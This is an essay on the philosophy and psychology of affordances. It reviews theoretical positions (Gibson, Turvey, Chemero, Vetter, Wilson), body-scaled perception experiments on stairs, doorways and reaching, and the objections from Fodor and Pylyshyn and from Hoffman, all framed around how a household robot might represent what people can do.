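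Wilson thinks that the physical properties underlying an affordance are enough to exert selection pressure. The slope was hard and uneven long before anything climbed it. This seems right as biology, although it implies that those properties weren't yet an affordance in Turvey's sense. Claire Michaels would extend the term to "generic affordances", such as the slope's being climbable by any animal with suitable limbs, whether or not such an animal exists.

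Vetter thinks that these authors are mostly describing different members of one bundle. Her example is a key whose shape lets it open any door with a certain kind of lock, even if nobody has ever made such a door. The key and a particular door together have the potentiality for the key to open the door. The key by itself therefore counts as able to open that door. It loses this power if a locksmith changes the lock, even though the key has not changed. The table applies this classification to the staircase.

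| What has the potentiality | Whose view | After the woman breaks her leg | In a world without climbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The staircase, for any creature with suitable legs and skills | Michaels (generic affordances) | remains | remains |
| The staircase, provided somebody can climb it | Turvey | remains | gone |
| The staircase, for this woman | Scarantino | gone | gone |
| The woman and the staircase jointly | Stoffregen, Chemero | gone | gone |

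("Gone" is a little strong for the broken leg. She might still get to the attic by sitting down and shuffling up backwards, which is another reason to think of possibility as a matter of degree.)

The potentiality in the last row gives rise to the two above it and requires the one in the first row, so all four are present whenever the woman can climb the stairs. Vetter concludes that which one to call an "affordance" is a merely verbal question. That seems right as metaphysics, provided one accepts her potentialities. It doesn't follow that an agent can use the four interchangeably, because they begin and end at different times.

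*Reality of Affordances* also defends the view that affordances are both relations and resources, but by way of category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. A category consists of objects and arrows from one object to another. A functor carries the objects and arrows of one category over to another and preserves the way the arrows combine. In this proposal, a functor represents seeing things from a particular perspective. A natural transformation η leads from one functor, *F*, to another, *G*. It supplies an arrow η<sub>*A*</sub> from *F*(*A*) to *G*(*A*) for every object *A*, such that for every arrow *f* from *A* to *B*,

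$$\eta_B\circ F(f)=G(f)\circ\eta_A$$

The proposal is to formalise the reality of affordances by means of such transformations.

As a toy example, let *A* be the bare staircase, *B* the same staircase with a carpet, and *f* the laying of the carpet. Let *F* describe each staircase as a set of treads and *G* describe it as a set of steps that the woman could take, and let η match every tread with the step onto it. The equation then requires that we get the same result whether we follow a tread through the carpeting and then find the step it supports, or find the step first and then account for the carpet. In this example the affordance is relational, since η connects two descriptions, one of which involves the woman. It also resembles a resource, since η covers every state of the staircase, including those in which nobody has climbed it.

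This is a precise way of saying that affordances don't depend on particular encounters. But the equation doesn't determine which descriptions to choose, and in the toy version someone has to include the woman's steps in *G* before the treads can map onto anything. The account handles a world without climbers no better than Chemero's does. Vetter's bundle explains both parts of the claim more simply, because one of its members is a relation and another can exist before any animal does.

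### What an agent would have to store

An engineer has to decide which of these to store in the database. The simplest choice is a property of the object, so that the entry for the attic staircase has a field "climbable" set to "yes". Mark Steedman's formalisation, which Şahin and colleagues review, is a richer version of this design. It links each kind of object to a set of actions (for a door, actions such as pushing and going through) and includes each action's preconditions and consequences, which makes it suitable for planning.

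Storing affordances with objects saves space, as a house with 300 objects and 20 actions needs only 6,000 fields. However, "climbable: yes" only records that somebody can climb the stairs, which is Turvey's sense of "affordance". It remains true after a resident breaks her leg, and a robot that relied on it would still send her up to the attic.

Relational definitions suggest indexing each entry by object, actor and situation instead. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) starts from such a relation, among an actor, an object and their environment. With five people and ten kinds of situation, such as darkness, wet treads or full arms, the same house would need 300,000 entries, most of which nobody would ever look up.

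Şahin and colleagues propose a third format for robots:

$$(\text{effect},\ (\text{entity},\ \text{behaviour}))$$

After a robot picks up a black can with its right hand, it stores the effect "lifted" with the entity "black can" and the behaviour "lift with right hand". These labels stand for what its sensors registered. Because the robot files the record under its effect, it can later look up every pair of entity and behaviour that would result in something being lifted. For the staircase, the effect would be reaching the attic, the entity would be the stairs as the robot senses them, and the behaviour would be climbing.

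Şahin and colleagues deliberately leave the actor out of this format because the actor is always the robot. They blame much of the confusion in the literature on authors who switch between three perspectives without saying so, and they illustrate the perspectives with a dog playing with a ball while a hidden person watches. From the dog's perspective, there is a ball it can push. From the environment's perspective, the ball has a list of affordances, such as pushing for a dog and throwing for a human. From the observer's perspective, the affordance of pushing belongs to the dog and the ball as a system. They regard the agent's perspective as the essential one for controlling a robot, and for a robot's own movements it probably is.

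A household robot also has to answer questions about other people, which puts it in the position of the observer. Its records of its own behaviour contain robot affordances. If it runs on wheels, every recorded attempt at the attic stairs will have failed, but that has no bearing on whether the woman can climb them. To represent human affordances, the robot has to include the person explicitly.

It is probably best to store facts about the object and the person separately and work out the affordance when needed. The entry for the staircase would hold its riser height, the depth and strength of its treads, and whether it has a handrail. The entry for the woman would hold how high she can step, how well she balances and what she can carry. A function would then take an action, an object, a person and a situation, and return a probability. This follows Vetter's view that the joint potentiality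 depends on what each party contributes. It also makes the agent easier to correct. If the woman breaks her leg, the agent can update its answers about the stairs, the stepladder and the bath by changing her entry.

The function can't determine an affordance from one stored measurement. Vetter argues that an affordance is distinct from the physical property underlying it, since people see that milk is nourishing without seeing the lactose that helps make it so. Many properties can also underlie the same affordance. A ramp would get the woman to the attic without any risers. Authors who define affordances relative to a form of life would include the customs of the household in the woman's entry, as well as the strength of her legs. For climbing stairs, at least, riser height divided by leg length is an obvious starting point.

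## Experiments on how people perceive what they can do

In the first published experiments on affordances, in 1984, Warren divided the height of a stair riser by a person's leg length. This is a body-scaled ratio, a measure of the environment divided by a measure of the body. Other psychologists then applied his method to doorways, seats, barriers and moving balls. They wanted to know whether such ratios predict what people can do, and whether people can see what they can do before they try.

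### Stairs

Warren showed a group of short people and a group of tall people steps of different heights and asked which ones they could climb. Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso (2018), in *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, explain that he looked for the critical height, which participants judged climbable half the time. The tall group accepted higher steps, as anyone would expect. But when Warren divided the critical height by leg length, the difference between the groups disappeared, and the limit came out at about 0.88 for both. (He took leg length to be standing height minus sitting height, according to *Climbability*, a short online note on the study.)

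Warren also derived this limit from the structure of the leg. If *L* is the length of the whole leg, *U* the length of the upper leg and *W* the length of the lower leg, the highest climbable riser is

$$R_c = L + U - W$$

The formula fits an idealised person who stands on one straight leg and raises the other thigh until it points upward. The hip is then *L* above the floor, the knee is *U* above the hip, and the foot hangs *W* below the knee. If the thigh and lower leg make up the whole leg, so that *L* = *U* + *W*, the limit is 2*U*, twice the length of the thigh. A ratio of 0.88 therefore corresponds to a thigh that makes up 44 per cent of the leg. Short and tall people share the ratio because their legs have much the same proportions. The limit would be lower for someone with unusually short thighs.

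Steps that people can barely get onto would make a bad staircase, so Warren also looked for the best riser height. He measured how much energy people used to climb stairs with different riser heights, and separately asked people which stairs looked most comfortable. Both methods gave a best height of about a quarter of leg length. The table applies the two ratios to climbers with 75 cm and 90 cm legs.

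| | Short climber | Tall climber |
|---|---|---|
| Leg length | 75 cm | 90 cm |
| Highest climbable step (0.88) | 66 cm | 79 cm |
| Preferred riser (0.25) | 19 cm | 22.5 cm |
| A 70 cm platform, divided by leg length | 0.93 | 0.78 |

A tall climber can step up onto a platform that is too high for a short one. A woman with 80 cm legs can step up about 70 cm at most, and she would prefer risers of 20 cm, like those on her attic staircase.

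People's judgements agree closely with the formula, but the formula only approximates what they can actually climb. Konczak and others compared younger and older adults in 1992 and found that leg length alone didn't explain how high an older person could step, because strength and flexibility mattered too. The older adults seem to have taken this into account. As Comalli, Franchak and colleagues (2013) report, the highest riser they thought they could climb matched the highest they could climb, as it did for students. A robot that applied the ratio of 0.88 to everyone would judge what older adults can climb less accurately than they did themselves. This favours Chemero's view that the organism's side of an affordance is an ability rather than a bodily measurement.

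### Doorways

Warren and Whang (1987) had people with narrow and broad shoulders walk through openings between 35 and 70 cm wide, and recorded when they turned sideways. Both groups started to turn when the opening was about 1.3 times their shoulder width, which is 52 cm for 40 cm shoulders and about 62 cm for 48 cm shoulders. *Visual self-motion information contributes to passable width perception during a bike riding situation* explains the extra width as a margin for sway and error, and notes that the ratio rose when participants walked faster.

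*Relating spatial perspective taking to the perception of other's affordances* (Creem-Regehr, Gagnon and colleagues, 2013) reports that participants judged openings as narrow as 1.16 times their shoulder width to be passable without turning. A person with 40 cm shoulders would judge openings of about 46 to 52 cm passable in this way, but would still turn to go through them. The lower limit seems to reflect what people think is possible, and the upper limit, about 1.3 times shoulder width, how much room they like to have. The upper limit is therefore the better guide for arranging furniture for other people.

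The larger ratio also varies with the walker. *How Does a Walker Pass Between Two People Standing in Different Configurations?* gives a figure of 1.60 from a study of elderly walkers. It also describes an experiment in which athletes ran between two balloons printed with pictures of defenders. American football players turned their shoulders less than tennis players, but this difference disappeared when they walked. The football players' skill at running through gaps therefore seems to have changed how they ran through them but not how they walked.

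### Seats seen from a pair of blocks

People don't look at their legs before they judge a step, so they need some other way to scale it to their bodies. Eye height is a good candidate because tall people have longer legs and higher eyes. The horizon ratio gives the height of a step or seat as a fraction of eye height. Leonard Mark tested this in 1987 by having people judge seats and stairs while standing on 10 cm blocks.

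The blocks change the relation between eye height and ability. Suppose the woman's eyes are 160 cm above the floor, the highest seat she can sit on is 72 cm, and the highest step she can climb is 70 cm. On the blocks, her eyes are at 170 cm. The highest seat she can sit on rises to 82 cm, because the blocks in effect lengthen her legs. But by Warren's formula the highest step is still 70 cm, because the blocks raise her hip by 10 cm and also add 10 cm beneath the foot she lifts. If she scaled up her old limits in proportion to her eye height, she would judge the highest seat to be 76.5 cm, which is 5.5 cm too low, and the highest step to be about 74 cm, which is about 4 cm too high.

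People must therefore relearn the relation, and Mark found that they do so quickly. Over 30 trials, his participants' judgements of seats became accurate again, although they never practised sitting with the blocks on. Creem-Regehr and colleagues also describe a follow-up in which Mark and others varied what participants could do while they looked. Participants recalibrated if they could walk around, lean to one side, or move their head or eyes. They did much worse if they looked through a peephole with one eye or rested their head against a wall. So they seem to have learned about their new height from how the view changed as they moved, which a single photograph can't show.

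People adjust to some changes to their bodies more easily than others. In other experiments that Creem-Regehr and colleagues review, people who were made wider by a T-shaped object held at their waist adjusted their judgements of openings almost at once. The experimenters thought this was because participants could feel how long the object was by moving it. New wheelchair users, by contrast, often judged that they could get through openings too narrow for the chair, at 0.92 times its width. Eight days of practice improved their judgements, but these were still less accurate than their judgements of whether they could walk through an opening.

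### From a boundary to a curve

Warren's critical height divides steps into climbable and unclimbable ones. Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, object that success doesn't switch from certain to impossible at a single point, because nobody can make exactly the same movement twice. They propose describing an affordance with a curve that gives the probability of success at each height, width or slope.

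Their example is a narrow-shouldered woman and a broad-shouldered man who walked repeatedly through openings of different widths. Franchak and Adolph counted a trial as a success if the walker got through without turning, and fitted a curve of the form

$$P(w)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here *w* is the width of the opening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. μ is the width at which the person succeeds half the time, and σ measures how gradually the curve rises. For the woman, μ was 46.6 cm and σ was 0.7 cm; for the man, they were 55.2 cm and 1.4 cm. (Franchak and Adolph call σ the variance, but they give it in centimetres, so it is presumably a standard deviation.) By this formula, the woman gets through a 46 cm opening about one time in five and a 48 cm opening about 98 per cent of the time. The man has the same chances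 at 54 cm and 58 cm, so his uncertain range is twice as wide.

This matters when comparing studies, because researchers have defined the limit of what a person can do in different ways. Some recorded the narrowest doorway or the highest step that a person ever managed, and others the point at which people succeeded on 50, 67 or 75 per cent of trials. A person's best performance is a particularly poor measure, since it lies further from the average for someone whose movements vary a lot. The number of trials and the spacing between the sizes tested also matter. Warren and Whang tested openings at 5 cm intervals, and almost all of the woman's curve would fit between two adjacent widths.

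The curve's position and sharpness can also change independently. Franchak and Adolph fitted curves to data from 178 infants between 10 and 18 months old who had walked down slopes. Infants who had been walking for longer could manage steeper slopes, and walking experience explained more of the variation (60 per cent) than age did (41 per cent). But their curves were no sharper than beginners' curves. An extra 8 degrees of slope added as much difficulty for an experienced walker as for a novice, although the experienced walker started from a steeper slope.

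Franchak and Adolph measure openings in centimetres rather than as multiples of shoulder width, because dividing by shoulder width assumes that the shoulders determine whether someone fits. One of their participants squeezed sideways through doorways throughout her pregnancy. The opening she needed grew and then shrank after the birth, following the depth of her torso, while her hip width stayed the same. But she could always fit through an opening narrower than the depth of her torso, because she could compress her body. In another study, hand width explained only 64 per cent of the variation in the openings that people could get a hand through, probably because people scrunch up their hands in different ways. Judgements of doorways also matched the space a walker needed, including sway, more closely than they matched shoulder width. A ratio such as 1.3 is therefore a convenient summary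 of one kind of movement, but a poor definition of "passable" for an agent to store.

If success is a matter of probability, whether to try depends on the stakes. Suppose getting through is worth *B* and failing costs *C*. An attempt with probability *P* of success is worthwhile on average if *PB* is greater than (1 − *P*)*C*, which means that

$$P>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

An action is worth attempting at any chance of success above 50 per cent if failing would be as bad as succeeding would be good, but only above 95 per cent if failing would be 19 times as bad. People don't necessarily calculate this, but Franchak and Adolph report that infants, students and people over 65 were all more cautious on ledges, where they might fall, than in doorways, where they might only get stuck. People also said they would leave more room when ducking under a metal barrier than under a foam one.

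People's judgements of what they can do don't always match how often they succeed. When people said which fly balls they could catch, their answers matched their best performance rather than what they managed half the time. Ishak, Franchak and Adolph (2014) compared the openings people could reach through with the ones they tried to reach through. Children from 16 months to 5 years judged less accurately than older children and adults. An agent therefore shouldn't assume that people can do whatever they try to do, especially if they are young children.

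### Judging what other people can do

In the experiments so far, people judged what they themselves could do, but a household robot would have to judge what others can do. People can do this from an early age. Rochat (1995), in *Perceived Reachability for Self and for Others by 3-Year-Old to 5-Year-Old Children and Adults*, asked participants whether they could reach an object and whether the experimenter could. Even the three-year-olds judged that the experimenter could reach farther than they could. Participants of all ages also allowed for the extra height when the experimenter stood on tiptoe. But both children and adults underestimated how far the experimenter could reach horizontally.

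Stoffregen and colleagues (1999), in *Perceiving affordances for another person's actions*, asked observers to judge the highest seat that a tall or a short person could sit on, and the seat height that person would prefer. When observers saw the two people standing next to a chair, their judgements ranked the two correctly. Such a ranking is enough to decide who should get the higher of two stools, but it doesn't guarantee that either stool is suitable. When the experimenters replaced the live scene with displays that showed only movement, observers could tell the tall person from the short one only if the display included direct information about the person's relation to the chair.

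Ramenzoni and others asked observers, who stood on the floor or on a step, how high they and another person could reach. The estimates were close to the true values for both, even though the step changed the observers' eye height. How high someone can jump is harder to judge because it depends on strength as well as size. Observers judged it better after watching the person lift something, which involves similar forces, but not after watching the person twist from side to side. Basketball players were better than novices at judging how high someone could reach by jumping, but no better at judging how high a seat someone could sit on.

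It isn't clear which movements an observer has to see to judge what another person can do. *Perceiving action-Scaled affordances for others*, a University of Utah thesis, describes an experiment in which some observers watched a person do squats and others watched the same person do calf raises. Which exercise they watched made no detectable difference to their estimates. The observers were generally accurate about how high the person could reach by jumping and less accurate about how far the person could long jump.

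Observers also sometimes project their own limitations onto other people. Ramenzoni and others had people wear ankle weights while judging how high they and someone without weights could jump. After walking around in the weights, they lowered both estimates. Creem-Regehr and colleagues suggest that people use their own ability as a baseline when they don't know enough about the other person's, and that better information might remove the effect. A wheeled robot can't jump, so it has no such baseline and would need information about the other person's ability from the start.

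*Perceiving the affordance of interceptability for another* (Damle, Bootsma and Zaal, 2025) extends this work to possibilities that disappear within a second. The researchers recorded one woman using a slider to move a paddle along the bottom of a screen to hit falling virtual balls. She called "no" as soon as she thought a ball was out of reach. Thirty-six students then watched replays of the ball and the paddle and called "no" when they thought she couldn't reach the ball. Their calls were similar to hers in number and timing, and depended on the same features of the ball's path. Neither practising the task beforehand nor hiding the last quarter of the ball's fall made a significant difference.

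In the recorded session, the woman was allowed to give up once she had called "no", so on some trials the students may have seen her paddle slow down or stop and inferred that the ball was out of reach. Damle and colleagues also compared the students with a single actor, chosen partly because she called "no" often. Even so, the result is encouraging for work on machines that have to learn about people by watching them, since the students saw her only as a moving rectangle.

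Two people's abilities together need not be the sum of their separate abilities. When adults judged whether they could walk through an opening beside a child, their judgements followed the sum of the two shoulder widths. But when pairs of adults actually walked through openings together, they needed less space than the sum of what each needed separately. Their judgements of the space they needed as a pair were also less accurate than their judgements for each person. A robot that has to leave room for a carer to walk beside someone therefore can't just add the space its database lists for each person.

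### The actions that researchers have tested

The classic experiments that *Reaching conceptual stability by re-articulating empirical and theoretical work on affordances* (2024) reviews concern stairs, doors, chairs, ditches, barriers and things to catch. In most of them, the researcher can vary one physical quantity, such as a height or a width, and find out within seconds whether someone succeeds. For basic bodily actions of this kind, the evidence is good that people distinguish what they can do from what they can't in a way that depends on their own bodies, and that researchers can measure where the change occurs. (Whether people do this by direct perception is another matter.)

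Most household objects don't fit this design. Whether someone can make tea with a kettle depends partly on grip strength, which a researcher could measure, but also on whether they know what the switch does. The classic experiments also leave out social facts, such as whose chair it is. Walkers who pass between people instead of through a doorway also have to consider personal space. Goals that take weeks to achieve fit the experiments even less well. A woman whose broken leg is healing may want to climb the attic stairs slowly every morning to get her strength back, and the probability that she reaches the top on a single attempt doesn't measure how much the exercise matters to her.

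The experimenters also chose which actions participants judged. Warren asked his participants whether they could climb a step, so their answers don't show whether they would have noticed that action without being asked. Someone who comes home tired with two heavy bags might see the same step as a place to sit.

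## Objections to the claim that affordances are real and directly perceived

Critics of Gibson often attack two of his claims together: that affordances exist whether or not anyone perceives them (affordance realism), and that animals perceive them without inference (direct perception). But someone could accept either claim and reject the other. For example, a sealed carton of spoiled milk affords poisoning even though a person has to infer this from the date on the carton. Koffka thought that people feel the pull of a postbox immediately, but that this pull exists in their experience and not in the physical environment.

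Gibson wrote that the central question for his theory was not whether affordances are real but whether light contains information for perceiving them. An engineer needs at least a modest form of affordance realism but can do without direct perception. Suppose the kitchen robot reports that a stool will hold the woman's father. There has to be a fact about whether it will, or nobody could count the report as an error when the stool collapsed. The robot's sensors must also register something that reliably correlates with that fact. But the father has no reason to care whether the robot detected the stool's strength directly or inferred it from the thickness of the legs.

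### Shoes and Leonardos

In *How direct is visual perception?*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981) argued that Gibson's theory is empty unless he limits what people can perceive directly. Nobody can correctly perceive a thing to be a shoe unless it is one, so all the things that people correctly perceive as shoes share the property of being a shoe. If there is no limit on which properties people can pick up, a psychologist can explain how they recognise shoes by saying that they pick up this one. The psychologist can also say that the art historian Bernard Berenson could tell a genuine Leonardo by looking because he picked up the property of being a Leonardo. Explanations of this kind are available for every perceptual achievement, so they do not show how people accomplish any of them.

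Gibson's theory needs a rule about which properties people can directly perceive, and Fodor and Pylyshyn considered three that he might adopt. He could restrict direct perception to "ecological" properties, but he seems to define these as the properties that animals like us can perceive, which is circular. He could restrict it to whatever strikes people as simply given. That would admit affordances but exclude texture gradients and other optical patterns his theory relies on, since hardly anyone notices them. Or he could say that people directly perceive whatever their perceptual systems respond to, but he set no limit on what a perceptual system can learn to respond to.

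The most promising rule for which properties can be directly perceived admits only those that occur in laws of nature. There are laws about gold but none about "my grandmother's favorite metal", even if that metal is gold, because gold would behave the same way if her taste changed. This rule excludes the property of being a painting by Leonardo, but it seems to exclude most affordances too. No law describes how edible things, as a class, structure the light. Many of them have characteristic colours and shapes, and there are laws about how those affect light, but then a person would have to infer from colour and shape that something is edible, and Gibson denied that people do this.

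Fodor and Pylyshyn propose their own experimental test of what vision detects. Light and the layout of a room normally vary together, so the test separates them to find out which one people's judgements follow. When a hologram produces the light without the layout, people see things that aren't there. When the lamp is switched off, the layout is unchanged but people see nothing. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that vision detects only properties of light, and that people infer everything else.

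Turvey, Robert Shaw, Reed and Mace replied in the same year. They accepted that the theory needs a limit and proposed natural law as that limit. In their usage, an animal perceives a thing only if a law connects that thing with the structure of the light, though the law need hold only at the scale and in the surroundings in which the animal lives. Recognising a masked man as the Lone Ranger is then a judgement, and they accepted that judgements can involve inference. They were concerned with the seeing an animal does in order to stand, run or climb. They held that an animal sees the ground as directly as it runs on it, without an image or anything else in between.

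Defenders of direct perception also doubted that inference could explain how animals perceive affordances, as their critics claimed. To infer that a stem is climbable, a snail needs a hypothesis about climbable things, so it must already be able to represent climbability. If it acquired that ability by inference too, it needed an earlier hypothesis, and so on without end. They added that a plant stem is both an obstacle to the marsh periwinkle and something to climb, so a snail that has merely identified a stem doesn't yet know how to treat it. Wilson (2021), in *Interface Theory vs Gibson*, concludes that animals must perceive properties such as climbability, and not just the things that have them.

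The puzzle proves less than that, because the stem also affords climbing at low tide, when the snail only mills around among the stems. A snail that perceived climbability directly would still need something else to make it climb when the water came in. Turvey and his colleagues had a better example in some South African limpets. Limpets above a certain size attack a small predatory snail but flee from a larger starfish, while still bigger limpets attack both. So "attackable" doesn't correspond to a species or to any measurement of the predator alone, just as "climbable" doesn't correspond to a height in centimetres. This is good evidence that a biologist needs affordances to describe what limpets respond to, but it doesn't show whether the limpets use inference.

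The appeal to laws answers the charge of triviality, but it makes the theory apply to far fewer cases. The horizon ratio relates a seat's height to the light by geometry, so height qualifies. But the same geometry doesn't let an observer tell whether the seat is pine or painted cardboard, and a cardboard seat doesn't afford sitting. In most kitchens, things that look like wooden chairs are wooden chairs, but no law of optics guarantees this. Even Gibson's leading example is therefore only partly law-governed. The regress is a real difficulty for anyone explaining how snails evolved, but an engineer can avoid it by giving the robot the category "climbable" or training it on examples that people have labelled.

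### Glass doors, quicksand and tombstones

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a theory of direct perception couldn't explain mistakes about affordances. If "directly perceives", like "knows", applies only when the perceiver is right, then someone who takes a toadstool for a mushroom isn't directly perceiving that it is edible, and the theory offers no account of what they are doing. If the phrase covers errors too, the theory's defenders have to explain how a process that involves no inference goes wrong. The usual explanation is that the person drew a bad inference from the toadstool's appearance, and it is hard to believe that people use one kind of mechanism when they are right and another when they are wrong.

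James Gibson described several such errors. In the 1960 visual cliff experiment, Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk extended a sturdy sheet of glass over a drop. Many crawling infants patted the glass but wouldn't move onto it, although it would have held them. A man who walks into a closed glass door makes the opposite mistake, which James Gibson noted a little dirt on the glass would have prevented. People can also mistake quicksand for sand. He explained that people misperceive when they pick up misinformation, and wrote that in both glass cases the optic array specified air.

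This conflicts with the idea that optical structure depends on its source by law. If the array can specify air where there is glass, it doesn't guarantee air. Later ecological psychologists have tried to remove the conflict in different ways. Shaw, Turvey and Mace (1982), in *Ecological Psychology*, deny that perception can be true or false. For them it is a state of affairs, like a footprint, and an animal's experience is "veridical" if it is good enough for the animal to live and reproduce. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already called an earlier version of this move "suicidal". The move is no use to an engineer, because a robot's report that a doorway is clear has to be true or false. The standard for "veridical" is also very lenient, since it could include the experience of someone who walks into a glass door but survives and has children.

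Wilson's answer is more useful. Dragonflies need to lay their eggs by water, and they find it by the way its surface polarises light. Polished tombstones polarise light in the same way, and dragonflies sometimes lay their eggs on them. According to Wilson, the dragonfly hasn't misperceived anything. It has correctly detected a surface that polarises light, and in its niche such surfaces are water. The law has a limited scope, and people took the dragonfly outside that scope when they put up polished stone. (Glass doors are a similar intrusion into the human niche.)

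The dragonfly needed a place to lay its eggs. If it perceives only the polarising surface, it doesn't perceive the affordance. It relies instead on a correlation between the two that usually holds, which is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's view. If it does perceive the affordance, it was wrong about the tombstone. Wilson can't easily claim both that the dragonfly perceives the affordance and that it made no mistake. Favela and Chemero (2016) argue that the problem of illusion disappears when we consider the whole interaction between a creature and its surroundings, and exploration does correct many errors. The infants who patted the glass, for example, got evidence from their hands that contradicted what they saw. But a person walking towards a glass door discovers it by exploration only on hitting it.

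Ecological psychologists can answer one version of the objection. A bird flies into a window that a person would avoid, apparently in the same light, and Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to the person's knowledge of windows. But the person may have learned to look for reflections and smears that the bird ignores, so that the two pick up different information. Experimenters could test this by removing the reflections.

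Misperception counts against direct perception but gives affordance realism some support. When we say that the man was mistaken about the doorway, we assume that the closed door blocked his way regardless of what he saw. Applied to robots, Wilson's idea of scope means that whoever installs a detector should record the conditions under which it works. A depth camera that reliably finds open doorways in a house with wooden doors may fail in an office with glass ones.

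### An inventory without end

The next objection is that realism about affordances seems to commit its defenders to more affordances than anyone could count. If every possible action corresponds to an affordance, and affordances exist whether or not anyone notices them, then a shelf holding a ten-volume encyclopaedia affords arranging the volumes in each of 3,628,800 orders. It also affords arranging them in each order slowly, or with the left hand.

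An endless list of affordances wouldn't have troubled Gibson, who wrote that the one environment contains many observers with "limitless opportunities" to live in it. A realist can add that an endless list isn't a contradiction, just as the infinitely many points on a ruler are no reason to doubt that the ruler exists. The possible orders of the encyclopaedia's volumes all follow from the width of the shelf, the size of the volumes and somebody's ability to lift them, so a realist who accepts those facts accepts nothing extra by accepting the orders.

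Wilson's narrower definition might shorten the list of affordances by counting only dispositions that are both relevant to action and perceptible. But a hidden door in a panelled room affords passage even though nobody can see that it does, and a definition that excluded it would abandon one of the main advantages of Gibson's concept. Wilson's definition also relies on the term "perceptible", which Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted defined.

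A related problem is that psychologists keep finding new uses for the word "affordance". Borowiecki (2025), in *Neural Mechanisms of Organism-Dependent Affordances*, lists mental, social, cognitive and "cascading" affordances, and quotes Baggs and Chemero's (2019) complaint that "no one knows what affordances are anymore". He attributes part of the confusion to circular reasoning, because ecological psychologists define affordances as possibilities for action but explain actions as what happens when an animal uses an affordance. Without an independent definition of action, they can't say where one action ends and another begins, so they can't count affordances either.

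Borowiecki avoids the circularity by treating actions as observable movements, which range from exploratory to automatic. For example, a novice moves hesitantly on a climbing wall, while an expert makes practised movements on the same wall. Neuroscientists can measure these movements, but they are too coarse a basis for distinguishing household actions, since locking the back door at night and locking a visitor out involve the same movement with the key.

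The proliferation of affordances doesn't refute realism about them, but it does show that realism is little help in deciding what an agent should represent. If every possible action has an equally real affordance, an agent can't decide which affordances to attend to by asking which are real.

### The argument from evolution

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues Manish Singh and Chetan Prakash argued in 2015 that evolution would never have produced the kind of perceiver Gibson described. In their interface theory, perception is like a computer desktop. A file's icon helps the user work with the computer's memory, even though nothing in the memory looks like an icon. They suggest that physical objects may be icons too.

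In Wilson's account of the argument, *W* is the set of states the world can be in, *X* is the set of experiences an animal can have, and *P* is the function that assigns an experience in *X* to each state in *W*. A realist strategy requires *P* to preserve at least some of the world's structure, such as the order of quantities from less to more, while an interface strategy does not require this. Hoffman and his colleagues simulated animals with different strategies competing for resources. In one example, a patch holds between 0 and 100 units of a resource, and the animal has only four possible experiences. The benefit is greatest at about 50 units and falls off on either side, as with water, where too little or too much can kill.

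To see why the strategies differ, suppose that *r* units bring a benefit of

$$f(r)=100\,e^{-(r-50)^2/450}$$

(The simulations used a bell-shaped curve like this one, but these numbers are only illustrative.) The realist animal divides the quantities into four equal ranges and has one experience for each. Patches with 52 and 74 units therefore look the same to it, although the first is worth 99 and the second 28. The interface animal divides the benefits into four ranges instead, so it can tell these two patches apart and always goes to the better one. But patches with 26 and 74 units look the same to it, because both are worth 28.

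In the simulations, interface strategies "routinely drive naïve realist and critical realist strategies to extinction". Realist strategies have a chance of surviving only when the benefit rises or falls steadily with the quantity, which Hoffman and his colleagues think is rare. They classify Gibson as a naive realist and infer that direct perception could not have evolved.

Wilson replies that Hoffman and his colleagues describe the wrong world, because they assume that what there is to perceive is the quantity a physicist would measure. Gibson held that animals perceive what things afford them, and that these affordances are just as much a part of the world. If so, the truth that matters to an animal is roughly the same as what benefits it, and a perceiver that tracks one also tracks the other. Wilson predicts that a strategy that faithfully preserved affordances would survive the simulations,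 and notes that Hoffman and his colleagues haven't tried one.

Hoffman's simulations can't decide between his view and Gibson's. If a programmer described each patch by its benefit to the animal instead of the quantity it contains, a realist animal that divided the benefit scale into four would have exactly the same experiences as the interface animal, and would do equally well. Hoffman and Gibson disagree about whether being good for a certain animal is a feature of the world, and there seems to be no reason to deny that it is. It is a fact about the patch and the animal that 52 units would do this animal more good than 74, even if no animal ever finds the patch.

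Wilson's reply also has a weakness, because an affordance isn't the same as a benefit. A pond affords drinking to a horse that has just drunk its fill, but drinking more would do the horse no good. Benefits change with need, but Gibson insisted that affordances don't. An animal that perceived only benefits would also have trouble improving its situation, because patches with 26 and 74 units would look the same to it even though the first needs more of the resource and the second needs less. The simulated animals never faced this problem because they only had to choose between patches. A robot that waters plants would face it, so it should represent how wet the soil is as well as the plant's health.

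Hoffman and his colleagues also proved a theorem, which they call the Invention of Symmetry, that the world need not share the structure an observer perceives in it, however complex and predictable that structure is. Wilson answers that the theorem applies to structure that observers construct by inference, whereas physical laws produce the structure in light. His answer is consistent, but it will only persuade people who already accept that such laws exist and that animals can exploit them.

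### Dispositions as inference-tickets

Some philosophers have looked for a position between full affordance realism and the view that affordances are useful fictions. *In the Pursuit of an Ecological and Enactive Theory of Affordances* (Sepúlveda–Pedro, 2021) examines one such attempt, Heras-Escribano's 2019 book *The Philosophy of Affordances*. Heras-Escribano considers affordances to be dispositions but is dissatisfied with both usual accounts of dispositions. On the account he calls Aristotelian, a disposition isn't real until the conditions for it to show itself are met. This would imply, absurdly, that gold wasn't malleable until somebody began to make jewellery. On the Platonic account, dispositions exist even if those conditions are never met, but this seems to require abstract entities that have no place in a natural science.

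His alternative comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who described statements about dispositions as "inference-tickets". Saying that the attic stairs are climbable for the woman licenses the inference that if she tries to climb them in ordinary conditions, she can be expected to reach the top. The statement doesn't describe a further fact beyond the stairs, her legs and what happens when she tries to climb. Philosophers call this view non-factualism.

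Non-factualism removes the worry about proliferation. Having an inference-ticket for each of the encyclopaedia's 3,628,800 possible orders is no more troubling than the fact that anyone who can add can do endlessly many sums. Non-factualism also suits engineers, since a function that returns the probability that the woman can climb the stairs is a probabilistic inference-ticket.

It is harder to reconcile with the rest of Heras-Escribano's theory. According to Sepúlveda–Pedro, he still endorses a form of realism, and holds that affordances and ecological information correspond one to one. But if "climbable" doesn't name a fact, it is unclear what the information corresponds to. He could say it corresponds to the facts that make the ticket valid, such as the height of the risers relative to the woman's legs. That would be enough for a robot, though it gives up some of what Gibson meant by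 perceiving an affordance.

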